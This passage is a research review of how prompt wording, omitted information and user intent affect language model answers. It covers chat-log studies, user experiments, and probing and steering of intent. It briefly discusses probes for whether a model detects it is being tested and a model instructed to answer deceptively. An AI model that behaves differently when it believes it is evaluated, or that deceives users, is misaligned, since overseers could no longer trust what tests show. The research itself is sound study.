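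*Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues, 2026) compared ten minimal prompts from earlier studies with ten that also explained the task and listed the permitted answers, for each of seven tasks. On multiple-choice questions, accuracy varied by 20 to 30 percentage points on average across the minimal prompts, but by 2 to 3 points across the more detailed prompts.

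The results for sorting texts into categories were less consistent. Full instructions lowered accuracy on a set of news articles for every model, and for two of the Llama models they sometimes made results more variable. Most of these failures involved models that had not been trained to follow instructions. Adding two worked examples per category helped more consistently.

Part of the improvement may come from how answers were scored. Pecher and colleagues often took the permitted answer with the highest probability as the model's choice. With minimal prompts, Llama-3.1-8B gave the permitted answers probabilities between about 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³¹, so the scoring compared words the model would almost never have written. This overlaps with Hua and colleagues' finding that rigid scoring exaggerates sensitivity. The two sets of prompts may also have differed in variety. When Pecher and colleagues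 couldn't find ten sufficiently different instructions, they had GPT-4o write more, and prompts that resemble each other tend to produce similar results.

Longer requests can leave out many smaller requirements. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, listed 60 requirements that developers might have for code explanations, travel advice and product descriptions. One was that a travel adviser should warn about the weather. They then wrote prompts that each stated a different subset of the 60. In 41% of cases, a model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time.

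After adjusting for conflicting requirements, the rate at which models met a requirement varied much more across prompts when it was unstated (a standard deviation of 7.9 percentage points) than when it was stated (0.8 points). These prompts differed in which other requirements they contained, so they weren't paraphrases of one request. The result still shows that unrelated parts of a prompt have more influence on requirements the prompt doesn't state.

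Stating every requirement in a prompt can also make a model less likely to meet each one. Models met about 98.7% of requirements when each appeared alone, but GPT-4o met only 85.0% when a prompt listed 19 of them. Yang, Shi and colleagues got better results from a program that chose which requirements to state and left out those the model already followed. The newest models they tested date from early 2025, and current ones may handle long lists better.

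Missing context also affects judges. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) took 1,881 underspecified questions from collections used to compare models and added plausible follow-up questions with answers. For "Is coffee good for you?", the added context might be that the user has high blood pressure. The context raised agreement on which of two answers was better by 3 to 10 percentage points among language model judges and by 3 to 5 among human judges. It also changed which model ranked higher in some comparisons. Some of the disagreement between judges of intent may therefore arise because prompts contain too little information to determine what the user wants.

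Full instructions don't remove every effect of wording. In the experiments by Zhan and colleagues, "exactly N words" left no doubt about the required length, but models still did better with some phrasings than with others. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) notes that models also answer the same personality questions differently depending on whether the options are labeled with letters or numbers.

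The two explanations make different predictions for paraphrase experiments such as Kunievsky and Evans's. In their question about a city department's monthly hours, the answer depends on the department's size, which a model has to assume if the prompt doesn't give it. A researcher could add "the department has 12 employees" to every paraphrase and measure articulation sensitivity again. A large fall would suggest that different wordings had led the model to assume different sizes. If sensitivity stayed the same, differences in assumed size would not explain it. The researcher would also need a baseline that adds an equally long but irrelevant sentence.

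## What users' own prompts show

Most of the experiments so far used prompts that researchers wrote or had a model write. This gives researchers some control over intent, but real users may rarely write prompts like these. Researchers can study users' own wording by collecting conversations people have already had with chatbots, but these logs don't record what each user wanted. Alternatively, they can give people a task, such as a programming problem, and let them write the prompts. The researchers then know the task, and the wording is still the user's own.

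### Requests for advice in chat logs

In *How You Ask Shapes What You Get*, Baek, Lee and Shin searched three public collections of conversations (WildChat, LMSYS and ShareChat) for opening messages in which someone wants help with a decision of their own, such as which laptop to buy, rather than with a task such as translating a text. Keyword and similarity filters cut about 1.77 million English messages to 535,612, and GPT-4o-mini classified 16,447 of those as requests for advice.

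Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 then marked the preferences, constraints and personal facts in each prompt. Baek and colleagues applied factor analysis, which replaces many correlated measurements with a few underlying dimensions, and found six:

- how specific and firm the requirements are
- how many requirements and facts the prompt contains for its length
- how often the user names alternatives or examples
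- how far the request concerns things one can check before choosing, such as price
- how much users say about their own situation
- whether the prompt is more like a long description or a short command

Four of these six dimensions were almost the same in WildChat and LMSYS, with a similarity of at least 0.97 out of 1. The last two in the list were less stable, at about 0.82. Shuffled data averaged 0.38, so all six are probably more than noise.

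Baek and colleagues also sorted the prompts into six groups by style and seven by topic. The association between the two groupings was weak to moderate, with a Cramér's V of 0.243 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (a perfect match). V fell to 0.150 when a stronger model extracted the features by a stricter standard. The association was much stronger for some topics than for others. Short, vague, personal prompts made up 46% of prompts about relationships and emotions, but only 14% of those about purchases, travel and similar decisions.

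A dimension can be weakly associated with topic but strongly associated with intent. Baek and colleagues open with two requests for a laptop, one listing a budget, memory and screen size, and the other asking for any suggestion. If both users need 16 GB of memory and only one says so, they share an intent and differ in articulation, but if the second user has no such need, their intents differ. The logs don't record whether the second user has that need, so several of the six dimensions may measure what people want as well as how they word it.

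### Two kinds of vague prompt

Two groups of prompts both leave a lot out. Users in one group wrote at length but stated few requirements. For example, someone who runs a fertility hospital described its main doctor and a patient abroad before making an indirect request. Users in the other group wrote short, vague, personal messages, such as one from a 60-year-old who felt they had achieved nothing. The baseline group is close to average on most dimensions.

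| Prompt group | Direct answer | Clarifying question | Options recommended (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 67% | 6.7% | 4.0 |
| Long, with little information | 19% | 8.1% | 0.8 |
| Short, vague and personal | 44% | 11.9% | 2.7 |

Models seldom answered the long prompts directly, and they asked for clarification only slightly more often than at baseline. They asked about the short prompts nearly twice as often as at baseline. Baek and colleagues conclude that missing information can't fully explain the difference, since both groups of prompts leave information out. They think models respond to how users present a vague request, and that a long account makes the missing information harder to notice.

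A regression compared prompts with the same topic group, assistant model, source collection and length. The odds of a direct answer to a long prompt were about 0.12 times the baseline odds without these controls and 0.23 times with them. The controls account for some of the gap, but a large gap remains. It also appears within each fifth of the prompts by length (30 to 48 percentage points) and within each topic group (19 to 54 points).

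The evidence about clarifying questions is less consistent. With the controls, the short prompts had about 2.2 times the baseline odds of getting a clarifying question. The estimate for the long prompts was 1.3 times, which could be due to chance (p = 0.11), but the p-value implies a 95% confidence interval that reaches about 1.7. In LMSYS alone, with a control only for length, the long prompts got significantly more questions. The combined data therefore show no reliable increase for the long prompts, but they don't rule one out.

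### Why the controls don't fix intent

Baek and colleagues make no causal claim, because they can't compare people with the same goal. Comparing people who write about the same topic is a poor substitute, because when two people write about the same job offer, one may want a recommendation and the other a draft reply to the employer.

A difference in what users want could produce the whole gap in the logs, even if wording had no effect. Suppose models give a direct answer to 70% of people who want a recommendation and 10% of people who want something else, however they word the request. If 95% of baseline prompts and 15% of long ones come from people who want a recommendation, the rates of direct answers are 67% and 19%, the same as in the logs. A difference in intent this large is unlikely, partly because GPT-4o-mini had instructions to reject writing tasks, but a smaller one could explain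 part of the gap.

Baek and colleagues checked for stray writing tasks by keeping only the long prompts that contain a question mark, and the rate of direct answers stayed at 20%. This check helps only a little, because someone who wants a reply to a letter may paste in a letter that contains questions.

The sample also depends on the filters. Baek and colleagues suspect that these favoured people who state their needs explicitly. If so, vague prompts are more common than they appear. The first filters rejected about 1.23 million messages. In samples of these, 0.4% to 1.6% were requests for advice, so the filters may have missed between 5,000 and 20,000 requests, compared with the 16,447 that the study kept.

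Another weakness is that Claude Haiku measured both the prompts and the replies. It assessed each reply without seeing the prompt, which reduces the risk that one judgement influenced the other, but no human checked its assessments of the prompts. Two people checked a sample of replies, including 25 to baseline prompts and 30 to long ones. One annotator found direct answers in 100% of the baseline replies and 43% of the replies to long prompts. The other found 92% and 93%, which is no gap, although Baek and colleagues write that both annotators reproduced the contrast. They attribute the second annotator's figures to a loose reading of the instructions. The size of the gap therefore depends heavily on what counts as a direct answer.

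In the same study, Baek and colleagues had another model edit real prompts, for instance by adding filler with no content, to check whether the names of their dimensions fit. The edits supported five of the six names, and filler strongly lowered the score for information relative to length. The researchers did not collect replies to the edited prompts. A better test would be to send the original and padded versions to a chatbot and see whether filler alone makes it less likely to answer or to ask a question.

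### Students who describe a program

Researchers who assign the task don't have to guess the goal from the prompt. *Substance Beats Style* (Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,749 prompts by 80 students who had taken one programming course. For each problem, the student saw the name and inputs of a function (a small program that turns inputs into a result) and three to five examples of correct results, but no description to copy. The student wrote a prompt describing the function, the model code-davinci-002 wrote the function from it, and the platform ran the function on the examples. If it failed, the student could revise the prompt.

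One problem was to total a grocery bill and add sales tax. A student explained the whole calculation, but the function failed. The student then added that the result should have no more than two decimal places, and the function passed.

Students and teachers often blame such failures on a lack of technical vocabulary. To test this, Lucchetti and colleagues took 953 prompts, the first and last that each student wrote for each problem. Experts marked every reference to 12 common programming concepts, such as lists and strings (pieces of text). The researchers then replaced the words for one concept at a time with other terms that students use, making 65 kinds of substitution. GPT-4o mini and two sizes of Llama 3.1 wrote functions from both the original and the changed prompts.

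Replacing students' unusual terms with standard ones did not reliably improve the success rate, and the reverse substitution sometimes lowered it, though usually not by much. The largest drops came from calling a list a "set", and all three models also did worse when "print" replaced "return". But in Python a set is a different data type from a list, and printing a result is a different operation from returning it. These substitutions changed the request, so even a model that followed the new wording would fail the tests.

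Experts also listed the information that each problem seemed to require, such as the rounding in the grocery problem. Lucchetti and colleagues call these items *clues*, and tracked them through 290 sequences of prompts, each by one student working on one problem. Final prompts that contained every clue succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 29% of those that lacked at least one. The gap was smaller with newer models, but still large:

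| Model | Every clue present | At least one clue missing |
|---|---|---|
| code-davinci-002 | 90% | 29% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50% | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 16% |
| A GPT-4o model | 86% | 46% |

Unlike the evidence on vocabulary, which comes from an experiment, the evidence on clues is correlational. Students who include every clue may also explain each one better. The experts also chose the clues partly by looking at successful prompts, so some association was almost inevitable.

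The students' revisions are more convincing evidence because the prompts being compared come from the same person. Some students got stuck in loops, revising a prompt only to get the same wrong results. About two thirds of the edits in these loops neither added nor removed a clue. Of the 44 sequences that escaped a loop, 13 did so when the student added a clue, 20 when the student added detail to an existing clue, and only seven through a trivial change.

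Wording did matter in a few prompts that contained every clue. One student wanted the total mass of the planets in a collection that also held other objects, and wrote that the function should check whether "the key is a planet". The collection was named "planets", so the phrase could also mean that an object was in the collection, and the model's code wrongly checked only for that.

### Patients, exam questions and lost information

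With a medical problem, people also have to decide which facts are relevant. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) ran a study with 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants read descriptions of an illness, drawn from a set of ten, as if they had it. They then chose a level of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions behind their choice. They were randomly assigned to consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that used whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet searches.

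When given the full descriptions, the models identified at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right level of care in 56.3%. Participants who consulted the same models identified a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and the right level of care in less than 44.2%. The control group identified relevant conditions more often than these participants, and the right level of care about as often.

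The transcripts show where the relevant conditions got lost:

| How often a relevant condition appeared | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the model's answer to the full description | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| In the conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| In the participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The fall from the first row to the second averages 26 percentage points. The models and illnesses are the same in both rows, so the difference must come from what participants told or asked the models. The further fall of more than 30 points has a different cause, because the model had already mentioned a relevant condition. Participants had to pick it out from an average of 2.2 suggestions per conversation, of which only about a third were correct. Scoring only the final answer would combine the effect of people's prompts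 with the effect of how they used the replies.

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations. In 16, the opening message left out information the model needed, and in seven of those the participant supplied more symptoms later. They also describe two participants who wrote very similar messages about a bleed around the brain. The model told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. The small difference in wording may have caused this dangerous difference in advice, but each message got only one reply, so it could also be due to chance.

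Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and current models are much stronger. A stronger model might ask for the missing symptoms or explain its suggestions more clearly. But better medical knowledge alone would mainly improve the first row of the table, which was already close to 100%.

When the study was repeated with GPT-4o playing the participants, these simulated users named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. The scenarios that were hard for the simulated users were not the ones that were hard for people. Prompts written by a model, like machine-made paraphrases, can therefore be a poor guide to what happens when people write their own.

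A similar loss occurs even when people can see the exact question. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) gave participants multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, and let them consult GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 8B however they liked. The dataset covers 396 questions and 7,336 conversations. The user asked nearly the same question as the benchmark, got an answer and accepted it in only 34% of the conversations analysed.

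Chang and colleagues examined questions that GPT-4o answered correctly in all 50 trials when it received the full text. Participants still answered some of these questions wrong in more than 300 conversations. GPT-4o gave the right answer in 36% of those conversations, a wrong one in 21%, and no clear answer in the rest. In 69% of all these conversations, the user's first real prompt was not a close restatement of the question. Users often asked something related but different, for example by leaving out information that a mathematics problem needed. The 69% figure would be more informative alongside the same figure for successful conversations, because many successful users probably departed from the original question too.

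Letting people write the prompts also narrowed the gap between models. GPT-4o scored 25 percentage points higher than Llama when each received the full question. When users wrote the prompts, its lead was 9 points, or 5 if they first tried to answer the question alone.

### Showing people a picture instead

If researchers describe a task in words, participants may borrow those words in their prompts. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, avoided this by showing each of 1,893 people a picture and asking them to reproduce it with an image generator. They gave each participant at least ten attempts and randomly assigned them to DALL-E 2, the newer DALL-E 3, or a version of DALL-E 3 in which GPT-4 rewrote their prompts without telling them. Because the same prompt can produce different images, the researchers generated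 ten from every prompt and averaged their similarity to the original picture.

People using DALL-E 3 came about 0.19 standard deviations closer to the target than people using DALL-E 2, and wrote prompts 24% longer. To separate the effect of the model from that of the prompts, Jahani and colleagues ran the DALL-E 2 users' prompts on DALL-E 3. This produced about half of the improvement. The other half came from the different prompts people wrote when using DALL-E 3. Those prompts brought no clear benefit on DALL-E 2, so what counts as a good prompt depends on the model.

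Participants were assigned a model at random, so differences between the writers are unlikely to explain why one group's prompts worked better on DALL-E 3. Nouns and adjectives made up about the same share of the words in both groups, so that group's longer prompts probably described more of the picture instead of just adding polite phrases. But Jahani and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say which changes to the prompts mattered.

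GPT-4's rewriting removed 58% of the benefit of DALL-E 3. It often added details that weren't in the picture participants wanted, or slightly changed what they had asked for. GPT-4 was given only their prompts, not the picture.

### Clarifying questions in practice

Tests with carefully written prompts may give a model little reason to ask for clarification. *Conversational Interaction for LLM-Based Clinical Text-to-SQL* (2026) reports that a system for turning questions about patient records into database queries asked for clarification after 24.8% of the questions that clinicians wrote themselves, but after only 1.8% of predefined, highly specified ones. The clinicians may also have wanted different or more complicated information, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of wording alone.

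The rate for clinicians is also higher than the 7% to 12% in the advice logs. A database query has to specify exactly which records to retrieve, but a chatbot can recommend a laptop without knowing the user's budget. So different rates may be appropriate, and a low rate is a fault only if the missing information would have changed the answer.

Clarifying questions may also affect how people judge the reply. *Is That Clear?* (2026) could help to isolate this effect. Participants receive everyday decisions with stated constraints, and the assistant either asks questions before it responds or responds straight away. The researchers assemble the responses from paragraphs that models wrote in advance, and two of the three responses that each participant sees violate a constraint. If people who were asked questions judge these responses differently, the difference can't come from better answers.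 Because the paragraphs are written in advance, the design also can't show whether asking questions leads to better answers.

Clarifying questions could also make chat logs more useful for studying intent, because users' answers add information about what they wanted that wasn't in the first prompt. Baek and colleagues used only the first message and reply of each conversation. Later messages would add this information only for conversations where the model's reply included a clarifying question, and those conversations may differ from the rest.

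### What an assigned task leaves open

When researchers assign tasks at random, people's traits no longer influence which task they bring to the model, but they still influence how each person words it. In the medical study, someone with more medical knowledge might write more formally and also mention more of the important symptoms. Comparing formal and informal messages about the same illness would then mix the effect of formality with the effect of the extra symptoms.

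Participants may also understand the same task differently. In the grocery problem, only one of the three examples shows that the function has to round its result. The items in that example cost 14.43 before tax, and adding 7% gives 15.4401, but the correct result is 15.44. A student who didn't do this calculation could believe that no rounding was necessary. The model could then do exactly what the student wanted and still fail the test. Researchers could check for this by asking students to predict the function's result for a new input before they write a prompt. This would show how the students understood the task without giving them words to copy.

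Study participants may also be motivated differently from ordinary users. Participants in *ChatBench* earned ten cents for each correct answer, and Chang and colleagues acknowledge that people might behave differently with questions of their own. Someone with a real headache also knows things about it that no written scenario includes, and can answer follow-up questions when a participant would have to guess.

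The hardest problem is that people who reword a prompt often change the information in it too. Articulation sensitivity calculated from many people's prompts for one task would therefore include the effects of omitted facts and misunderstandings. The same problem complicates Lucchetti and colleagues' result about vocabulary. If a prompt fails because it doesn't mention rounding, correcting its terms probably won't fix it, so better vocabulary may seem useless even if it would help in a complete prompt.

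Researchers could test this by making four versions of each student's prompt: the original, one with the missing clues added, one with standard terms, and one with both changes. If standard terms helped only when the clues were present, that would suggest that vocabulary matters but the missing information had hidden its effect.

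## What measurements inside models add

Even when a prompt contains every relevant fact, a model can respond wrongly for two reasons. Suppose someone hoping to share good news tells a model that they have finished building a bookshelf, and the model replies with tips on sanding. The model may not have registered what the person wanted, or it may have registered this but given tips anyway because its training made them the usual response to a finished project. The reply is the same in both cases, so measures based only on replies, such as articulation sensitivity, can't distinguish them.

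Researchers who can run a model themselves can also examine its intermediate calculations. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers, called *activations*, for every token. A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a property of the text, such as its intent, from these activations. A *linear probe* gives each activation a weight and adds up the results:

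$$\hat y = g(w^\top h + b)$$

Here h is the list of activations, w the weights, b a constant, and g a function that turns the sum into a prediction. The weights define a direction along which the activations for the two intents differ.

An accurate probe shows that the activations contain information about the intent. However, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of such methods, notes that this information may be left over from earlier processing and have no influence on the answer. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, considers this a main limitation of probing. Researchers therefore also alter the activations to see whether the answer changes. *Steering* adds a chosen direction to the activations, while *activation patching* copies activations from one run of the model into another.

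### Sharing a project or asking for a critique

In July 2026, a researcher used probes and steering to study messages about finished projects. Eight openings shared the project without asking for an evaluation, and eight asked for a critique. The researcher combined each opening with 60 objects and used the same endings for both intents, such as "Okay, here it is: the [object]. It works now." The probe used only the activations at the last token. Since the endings were identical, any difference there had to come from information the model carried forward from the opening.

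The researcher trained the probe on seven pairs of openings and tested it on the eighth, with each pair held out in turn. In six open models from four families, the probe identified the intent with 100% accuracy at its best layer. A *bag-of-words* classifier, which uses the words in a message but ignores their order, scored 46% to 48%, about chance. When the researcher skipped the held-out test and used openings with distinctive words, the probe was perfect at every layer, even very early ones, so without that test a probe can succeed by detecting wording instead of intent.

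The probe might still have been detecting whether the message contained any request. To test this, the researcher rewrote the sharing messages as requests too, such as "please just celebrate this with me, I really don't want any notes". The probe's accuracy at the best layer stayed between 96% and 100% in the four models tested, while the bag-of-words classifier's accuracy rose to 69%.

The models' replies were less reliable. The table shows how often each model responded to a shared project without offering feedback, before and after the researcher steered it in the direction of sharing:

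| Model | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 95% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 82% | 90% |
| Mistral-7B | 88% | 92% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 93% | 96% |

The first three models gave unwanted feedback in 35% to 43% of their replies, even though a probe detected with perfect accuracy that the user hadn't asked for it. The other three had little room for improvement.

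The size of this gap depends on how replies are scored. The researcher counted a reply as offering feedback if it contained certain phrases. A second method, which compared the reply's overall meaning with examples, put Qwen2.5-7B at 90% without steering instead of 60%. The researcher argues that the second method misclassified warm replies that congratulated the user and then added a few tips, which seems plausible. Some users might welcome a gentle tip after the congratulations, so not every such reply is a failure.

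### What the held-out openings leave open

The experiment had 960 combinations of opening and object but only eight pairs of openings, and the number of pairs matters more for whether the probe would work on new wording. Even if the eight pairs were a random sample of what users might write, success on all eight would be compatible with failure on up to about 31% of new pairs. They weren't a random sample, because one person wrote them all, and the sharing messages might have a common mood or rhythm that a language model detects but a bag-of-words classifier misses.

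Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, shows that a probe can fail when wording and intent go together in its training data. Devbunova trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B's activations to distinguish test questions from ordinary requests, as other researchers had done, then rewrote ordinary requests in the format of a test, for example as multiple-choice questions. The probe labelled 94.5% of these rewritten requests as tests. A probe trained on both kinds of prompt in both formats made this mistake only 7.2% of the time.

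This is the same remedy as in a prompt experiment, where every intent should occur with every style. It may not have removed every cue here, because all the ordinary requests, whatever their format, came from one collection of chats. The improved probe could have learned to recognise topics typical of that collection.

The direction researchers find can also depend on their own wording. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, combined six ways of announcing a test with six ways of suggesting ordinary use, and put the same task text inside all of them. Each of the 36 combinations gave a direction meant to represent the same thing. Directions from the same combination but different tasks were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.9995, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Directions from different combinations had an average similarity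 of only 0.37.

A direction based on eight pairs of openings should depend less on any single phrase than Noël's directions, which each came from one pair of framings. But nobody knows how similar the direction would be if another person wrote eight new pairs. Noël's work suggests an easy check, in which several people write the openings independently and the resulting directions are compared.

The July experiment included a small test of this kind with 23 freely written messages, such as "just got back from my first 5k, didn't stop once". The probe classified all of them correctly, and steering raised the share of suitable replies to the sharing messages from 62% to 100%. But the researcher wrote these messages too, and describes the result as a basic check rather than evidence about real users.

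### Whether steering changes only the intent

Steering improved the replies, which suggests that the direction influences what the models write and isn't just leftover information. For four of the six models, the researcher chose the layer to steer using the same messages that measured the result, which tends to make the effect look larger. For the other two, the researcher repeated the test with separate messages, and suitable replies still rose from 70% to 100% for Qwen2.5-3B and from 53% to 87% for Llama-3.1-8B.

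Any large disturbance might change a model's behaviour, so the researcher also pushed the activations equally far in 48 random directions. For each direction, they counted how many of 24 replies offered feedback when steering towards critique, and subtracted the number when steering towards sharing. For Qwen2.5-3B, the difference was 14 with the learned direction and at most 13 with a random one. For Qwen2.5-7B, it was 16 and at most 15. If the learned direction were no different from the random ones, it would come first out of 49 about 2% of the time. This is decent evidence that the learned direction differs from random ones, although it beat the best of them by only one reply in each model.

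The result also depended on reply length. When the researcher let Qwen2.5-3B write 100 tokens instead of 45, the difference fell to 4, well below the largest random effect of 12. The model began by congratulating the user, then returned to giving feedback. For Llama-3.1-8B, the learned direction stood out only in the longer replies.

It is harder to tell what the direction represents. When the researcher steered the two smaller Qwen models towards sharing on messages that explicitly asked for a critique, their rates of giving feedback fell from 77% to 7% and from 80% to 12%. Steering could have caused this by changing the intent that the models inferred or by simply suppressing feedback.

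To separate these explanations, the researcher estimated a direction for feedback itself, using replies with and without feedback. This direction was nearly perpendicular to the intent direction, with a cosine of 0.09 to 0.13. However, noise in either estimate would lower the cosine, and two different directions can have the same effect later in the network. Steering the model and then asking it what the user wanted would be more informative. If the answer changed along with the feedback, that would support the first explanation.

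An edit to the activations, like an edit to the prompt, can be a compound treatment. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) distinguishes interventions that leave some of the target information behind from those that damage correlated properties. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) reports that steering one behaviour systematically changes others.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, warn that an intervention can also push a model's activations outside their normal range. The resulting state can activate pathways that ordinary prompts never use and still produce the behaviour the researcher expected. They illustrate this with a circle. Suppose a model's normal activations have two coordinates and fill a circle of radius r around zero. An intervention that takes the first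 coordinate from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) combines two normal points into (r, r), which is about 1.41r from the centre and therefore outside the circle.

Grant and colleagues stress that leaving the normal range doesn't make a result wrong, since some changes have no effect on later calculations. Steering in the July experiment probably left that range, at least for Qwen2.5-3B. The researcher added a vector as long as the model's average activations at that layer, and a vector 1.5 times as long made the replies incoherent.

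### Represented but not used

The researcher also compared layers. Without steering, Qwen2.5-3B gave suitable replies to 65% of the sharing messages.

| Layer of Qwen2.5-3B | Probe accuracy | Suitable replies when steering at this layer |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 76% | 60% |
| 24 | 100% | 67% |
| 28 | 99% | 100% |
| 33 | 98% | 88% |

At layer 24, the probe already identified the intent perfectly, but steering there hardly changed the replies. The researcher suggests that the model represents the intent first and only later uses it, or fails to use it, when composing a reply. They also point out that many features show this pattern, including ones that models act on. The table includes no such feature for comparison, so it doesn't explain why the model offered unwanted feedback.

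Two further pairs of intents gave different results. One contrasted people who wanted to vent with people who wanted a solution. The probe was at least 97% accurate in two models, and steering raised the share of suitable replies to venting from 70% to 98% in Qwen2.5-3B. But it is hard to write a request to vent without words about venting, and the bag-of-words classifier reached 79% accuracy, so the wording alone revealed much of the intent.

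The other pair contrasted people who wanted support with people who wanted help, and the messages only implied which. The probe was 71% to 86% accurate, compared with 57% for the bag-of-words classifier, so this intent is at least partly decodable. But steering failed the test for this pair. Some random directions changed the replies more than the direction the probe found, so there is no good evidence that the probe's direction affects what the models do.

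A probe can also combine features that the model uses with others it doesn't. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe for truthfulness in Gemma-2-9B, which had been told to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They split the activations into thousands of features and ranked them twice, by importance to the probe and by importance to the model's answer. Only about 12% of the top features appeared in both rankings. Removing 16 of these shared features reversed 13% of the answers, compared with 6% for 16 features important only to the probe and 1% for random ones.

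A model can also use information that a probe barely detects. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that in the middle layers of image models that count objects, changing an object's activations could alter the count even though a probe found little information about the count there. A failed probe therefore doesn't prove that a model lacks information about the user's intent.

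A model might represent a request and still not carry it out, for several reasons. *ASA* (2026) reports that a probe can detect almost perfectly whether a request requires a software tool, but that models don't reliably call the tool. A tool call must follow an exact format, which a model can get wrong. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) compares prompts that describe a task with prompts that give examples of it. Both engage some of the same components, and performance depends on how strongly those components are engaged. Wording may therefore affect both whether a model represents a task and how strongly.

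### Grammatical form and political stance

Huang, Padó and Weeber (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance*, used activation patching to study how grammar changes a model's answers. They asked four open models to rate their agreement with 239 policy statements on a seven-point scale. They then rewrote the statements in six ways. Two reversed the meaning, by adding "not" or using an opposite. The other four were meant to preserve it:

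- a change between active and passive voice
- a sentence beginning "It is … that"
- a sentence beginning with a word such as "What", as in "What organisers should be able to request is …"
- a verb phrase in place of a verb, such as "make a request for" instead of "request"

A flip means that a model clearly took the wrong side after a rewrite, for example by still agreeing with a statement after its meaning was reversed. Depending on the rewrite, flip rates ranged from 3.5% to 27% for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma-3 model and from 0% to 19% for the 12-billion-parameter one. The smaller model's ratings typically moved by 0.6 to 1.2 points after a rewrite that should have preserved the meaning, more than random variation between answers would explain.

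The larger models flipped less often, partly because they gave more neutral or uncertain answers, which Huang and colleagues excluded. Huang and colleagues also split the variance of the ratings using the method of Kunievsky and Evans. For the "It is … that" sentences, the variance from wording fell from 0.76 in the smaller Gemma model to 0.42 in the larger one. But the variance between policy statements fell by about the same proportion, from 2.29 to 1.29, so wording mattered about as much relative to content in both models. For changes of voice, the larger model improved by both measures.

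Variance from wording is harder to interpret when a rewrite reverses the meaning. A model that handles "not" correctly should change its answer, but the published formula counts that change as sensitivity to wording. The flip rate is the better measure for those rewrites.

Some of the other rewrites may also alter the meaning slightly. "It is the vaccination certificate that organisers should be able to request" suggests a contrast with something else they should not request. Changing "request" to "make a request for" adds no such emphasis and affected the models least, so emphasis may have caused some of the shifts, although this rewrite was possible for only 122 of the 239 statements. Huang and colleagues checked the rewrites by hand but acknowledge that small differences in meaning may remain.

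For the patching experiment, they ran a model on the original statement and saved its activations at the last token of the prompt. They then ran it on the rewritten statement, replaced the activations at one layer with the saved ones, and calculated

$$R = 1 - \frac{d_{\text{patched}}}{d_{\text{rewritten}}}$$

Each d is a distance from the original response distribution, one measured with patching and the other without it. R is 1 if patching fully restores the original answer and 0 if it makes no difference. Replacing the whole output of a middle or later layer gave the strongest restoration.

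High restoration in the last layers is expected because the model calculates its one-digit answer from the activations at this position. Replacing the final layer's output there would restore the original answer regardless of what had changed it. How early restoration begins is more informative. *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* (2026) found a related pattern in a model that answers questions about images, where earlier layers were more sensitive to a question's exact wording than later ones.

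Patching located much the same layers for rewrites that preserved the meaning and those that reversed it. For the reversed statements, Huang and colleagues used only cases where the model had correctly changed sides, so the model was reacting to a change in meaning in those cases and to a change in grammar in the others. They think both kinds of change reach the answer through a shared mechanism. They also note that patching finds where an intervention is enough to restore the answer, not where the change began. Finding the origin would require patching earlier tokens, including the rewritten words, which is difficult because the two versions often differ in length.
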